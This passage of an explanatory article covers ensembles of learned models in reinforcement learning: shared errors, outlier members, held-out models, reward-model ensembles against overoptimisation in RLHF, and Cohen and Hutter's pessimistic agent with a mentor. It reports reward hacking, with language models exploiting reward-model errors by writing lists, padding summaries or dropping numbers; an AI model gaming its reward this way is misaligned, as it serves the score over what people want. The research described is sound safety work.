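where disagreement is the variance of the predictions around their average. Adding models shrinks only the second part of the error, and the shared error c does not affect disagreement at all.

Afrin and Shihab also prove that no calculation from the predictions alone can recover the shared error. If every model overestimates an action's value by 3, the predictions are the same as those accurate models would make if the action's true value were 3 higher.

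Searching for the best action amplifies these errors. In the earlier example, a policy chose among 1,000 untried manoeuvres that were all worth 0, using estimates whose errors had a standard deviation of 1. The table shows how far the highest estimate exceeds the true value when the policy uses an average of several models.

| Correlation between models' errors | One model | Average of 5 | Average of 100 | Disagreement among 5 |
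|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 | 1.4 | 0.3 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 3.2 | 2.5 | 2.3 | 0.40 |
| 0.9 | 3.2 | 3.1 | 3.1 | 0.08 |

As the correlation between the models' errors rises, their average becomes less reliable, but the models also agree more. A penalty on disagreement would therefore be smallest where the average is least reliable.

Real ensembles can be closer to the lower rows than to the top one. In one test by Afrin and Shihab, averaging four judges reduced the error only as much as averaging about 1.5 independent judges would. That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56, at which averaging any number of judges would reduce the error less than averaging two independent ones.

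Disagreement between the models in an ensemble can be an unreliable guide to a learned model's errors, as Lu and colleagues and Kim and Sreenath found in half-cheetah experiments. For models that score language, Afrin and Shihab cite a 2022 study by Gleave and Irving in which estimated uncertainty was only weakly related to error.

### Outlying members

An ensemble with varied errors has a different weakness: a planner that uses its most extreme prediction may rely on its least accurate members. Pacchiano, Ball and colleagues (2020) observed this in *Towards Tractable Optimism in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They studied optimistic planning, a way to explore in which the program assumes the best outcome that any member predicts. At each simulated step, their program used the highest predicted reward and the predicted next state with the highest estimated value. It most often chose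 the networks whose predictions lay furthest from the ensemble's mean, and these were the least accurate.

A pessimistic planner, which uses the lowest prediction, can make the same mistake in the other direction. Suppose four networks have errors with a standard deviation of 1 and a fifth has errors with a standard deviation of 5. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the fifth network gives the highest prediction about 42 per cent of the time and the lowest prediction another 42 per cent. With five equally accurate networks, each figure would be 20 per cent.

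Pessimistic mistakes can also last longer, because a pessimist avoids an underrated action and so never collects the data that would show it was safe. An optimist who tries an overrated action in the real system collects data that can correct the network.

Pacchiano and colleagues limit outliers with a "model radius", excluding any member whose expected return is more than a set distance from the mean across members. The worst network still had nearly as much influence as before when the radius was 5, but the program used all the networks almost equally with a radius of 0.1.

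The next table shows the mean number of real steps needed to learn to balance a simulated pendulum, over ten training runs for each setting.

| Radius | 3 networks | 5 networks | 10 networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,850 | 2,350 | 3,300 |
| 5 | 2,000 | 2,575 | 3,225 |
| No limit | 2,000 | 2,775 | 5,850 |

The limit made a large difference only with ten networks. Without it, learning slowed as the ensemble grew, because each extra network added another chance of an extreme error. ME-TRPO instead improved with more networks, because it picks among them at random rather than choosing the most extreme.

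A radius is a crude test of quality because it measures distance from the other members, not accuracy. The outlier may be the only member that is right, as sometimes happened in the locked-door task. A large error can also move the mean. If four members predict returns of 9, 10, 11 and 50, the mean is 20, and a radius of 5 excludes all of them.

MBPO uses a different filter, which Pacchiano and colleagues describe as undocumented. It trains more networks than it needs and simulates only with the best-performing ones. This removes networks that predict poorly on the available data, but it cannot identify those that will fail elsewhere.

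### Models held out from training

Even if no model is unusually bad, a policy can overfit a small ensemble by finding actions that happen to score well in those particular models, as Kurutach and colleagues saw. ME-TRPO checks whether the policy improves in each network, but this is only a partial safeguard because the policy was trained on those same networks.

A better test keeps some models out of training, as statisticians hold back part of their data. Suppose again that a policy picks the best of the 1,000 worthless manoeuvres using the average of five models. If the models' errors are independent, the five-model average gives the chosen manoeuvre a value of 1.4, but a sixth model gives it 0 on average, which is correct. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the five-model average is 2.5 and the sixth model gives about 2.1 on average. The sixth model then reveals only a sixth of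 the error, because it shares the rest.

Held-out models therefore need to differ from the training models in ways that could matter in reality. Another network trained on the same data with a new random seed may not differ enough. A simulator with a different torso mass, like those Rajeswaran and colleagues used to test their hopper, is a more demanding test.

### Reward models for language models

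Shared errors matter especially for language models trained with human feedback. People compare pairs of responses, and a reward model learns to predict which they would prefer. The language model then learns to write responses that the reward model scores highly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes how this can fail even if the reward model is accurate on average, because optimisation can concentrate on the responses that the reward model overrates. This is called reward hacking or overoptimisation.

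If a whole response counts as one action, the problem has a single step, so averaging the scores of several reward models adds no error. Any failure comes from the reward models or from the rule for combining them.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three such rules: the mean score, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. They used a reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of human judgement, so that the true reward was known. They then trained five much smaller reward models, usually with 44 million parameters, on its preferences, using the same data for each and changing only the random seed. In some tests, they reversed 25 per cent of the preferences to imitate disagreement between people.

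They first optimised by generating up to 12,500 responses to each prompt and picking the one with the highest combined score. With clean data, all three rules improved the true score by up to about 30 per cent over a single reward model. With noisy data, the gain was as much as 75 per cent, but the mean overoptimised, so the true score began to fall as the search continued. The minimum and the variance penalty avoided this.

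When the researchers used reinforcement learning instead, the minimum and the variance penalty reduced overoptimisation but did not eliminate it. Eliminating it also required a small penalty for departing from the original language model. With a single reward model, that penalty had to be 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced performance.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (*Helping or Herding?*, 2023) reached a less favourable conclusion using human preferences. They also varied pretraining, the first stage, in which a network learns from general text before fine-tuning adapts it to a task. They pretrained five networks with different random seeds and fine-tuned each five times, giving 25 reward models for each task and network size.

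The 25 models were about equally accurate on ordinary test data, but they diverged under optimisation. When two reward models with different pretraining each picked the best of 16 responses, they chose different responses more than half the time on two of the tasks. Reward models from other pretraining runs also scored a model's top picks much lower than the model itself did. Reward models from the same run gave those picks higher scores than models from other runs did, so using them as the held-out models would have missed part of the problem.

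Ensembles whose members had different pretraining worked best. In a task of summarising Reddit posts, a larger reward model rated the chosen summaries above those of the original language model 85.3 per cent of the time when a single reward model made the choice, 87.3 per cent when five with the same pretraining did, and 90 per cent when five with different pretraining did.

Here the mean was usually the best or close to it, and the minimum was generally worse. These results may differ from Coste and colleagues' partly because Eisenstein and colleagues picked from at most 64 responses instead of 12,500. But the two studies also used different data and reward models.

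Some errors survived in every ensemble. In the helpful-assistant data, about 8 per cent of responses were lists, but after reinforcement learning roughly half were. The Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original posts. When the goal was factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. Every reward model in the ensemble rewarded these changes, so no rule for combining the scores could have prevented them. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that optimisation moves responses far from the training data, where all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

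### Merging the reward models

Running five reward models takes a lot of computation. Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, instead fine-tune several copies of one pretrained network and average their weights, the numbers that determine what a network computes, to produce a single reward model. They report that in summarisation tests, a language model trained with this reward model had a 79.4 per cent win rate against one trained with an ordinary reward model.

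Averaging worked here even though averaging a simulator's parameters gave the wrong stopping distance in the braking example. *WARM* relies on the observation that copies fine-tuned from the same pretrained network are "linearly mode connected", which means that networks part-way between them also perform well. But this requires the members to share their pretraining, and Eisenstein and colleagues found that such members have more errors in common. Averaging the weights also leaves a single score, so disagreement between the members can no longer be measured.

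Other methods save computation by sharing most of the network among ensemble members. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) adds several output layers to one network and takes the minimum of their scores. According to *UMM-RM* (2025), an earlier comparison found that giving each member a small set of extra weights throughout the network was more effective against reward hacking than giving it only its own output layer. *PIRA* (2025) still calls the robustness that ensembles provide "partial".

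Afrin and Shihab's recent tests also give little reason to prefer a more elaborate rule. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems, and five judges scored them. At least one answer was correct for 44 of the problems. Choosing by the mean score gave a correct answer for 12 of these, using the minimum or a disagreement penalty gave 13 each, and using the best single judge gave 9. These differences are small enough to be chance. However, five judges beat single judges by 2.8 percentage points when the results were averaged over every possible panel. Larger tests might show a clear difference between the rules, but here every rule failed to pick a correct answer for most of the 44 problems.

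### Checking against outside evidence

To find an error that all the judges share, an analyst needs an independent measure of quality, which may have errors of its own. If an outside reviewer underrates a response by 2, all the judges appear to overrate it by 2, as if they shared an error. Afrin and Shihab prove that a second reviewer solves this problem if the two reviewers' errors are independent of each other and of the judges' errors. Each reviewer's own errors then cancel out on average when the analyst compares the two sets of results.

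Good reviewers may be hard to find. When Afrin and Shihab used two reward models from different families as reviewers, the models' scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. The researchers also tried to calculate a guaranteed limit on the judges' errors, but with 80 pairs of answers it was too loose to be useful. They estimate that a useful limit would need about 100,000 pairs.

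Models of physical systems are easier to check, because the real next state shows whether a prediction was right. But this works only in situations that someone has observed, and a policy may exploit errors elsewhere.

### Deciding which models to admit

A planner who considers more models is less likely to miss a good one, but each bad model she adds makes her worst-case policy more cautious. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, by Cohen and Hutter (2020), mentions experiments by Gaskett in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good. Cohen and Hutter's agent therefore ranks the models by posterior probability and admits them from the top until their total probability exceeds a threshold β. It then chooses the policy with the best worst case across the admitted models.

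In the earlier inflation example, the main model had a probability of 0.98, and a rival with a probability of 0.02 predicted that low inflation would cause a disaster. With β = 0.95, the main model's probability exceeds the threshold, so the planner ignores the rival and lowers inflation. With β = 0.99, she has to include the rival, so she keeps inflation high. Conditional value at risk instead selects models by their returns. A planner who averages over the worst 5 per cent of cases includes the rival and also keeps inflation high.

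Cohen and Hutter's agent also has a mentor, who may be a person or a policy known to be safe. The agent hands a decision to the mentor when the mentor seems likely to do much better than the agent would in its worst case. In the long run, the agent performs at least as well as the mentor and asks for help less and less often.

The safety guarantee concerns events that have never happened before. The probability that the agent itself ever causes such an event E for the first time is at most

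(1 − β) / (c w),

where w is the prior probability of the true model. To see what c means, imagine a model that matches the true one until E happens and then predicts zero reward for ever. Its prior probability is c times that of the true model.

As long as E has not happened, both models fit the data equally well, so evidence cannot rule out the pessimistic one. If β is high enough, the agent keeps that model among those it considers. Any policy that would immediately cause E then has a worst case of zero, so the agent either chooses another policy or asks the mentor. Nobody has to describe E in advance or even know that it is dangerous.

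The threshold may have to be extremely high. If w = 0.01 and c = 0.1, β = 0.95 gives a bound of 50, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1. To reduce the bound to 1 per cent, β must be 0.99999. Having the mentor make all the decisions for a period before the agent takes over can raise the probability of the true model. If that probability rises to 0.9, a β of about 0.999 is enough for the 1 per cent bound.

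The guarantee also assumes that the original list includes the true model and a pessimistic model for every event the guarantee is meant to cover. Cohen and Hutter meet the second condition by including every model up to a chosen level of computational complexity, which makes the calculation impractical except for very simple sets of models. Real rewards must also stay above zero. The mentor may still cause the event, and the agent avoids new events whether they are harmful or beneficial.

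An ensemble of five or ten similar networks is unlikely to include these pessimistic models, because nothing in training pushes the networks to predict disasters that are absent from the data. MOReL adds a similar pessimism by hand with its HALT state, but only where its networks disagree, so it can miss an error that they all share.
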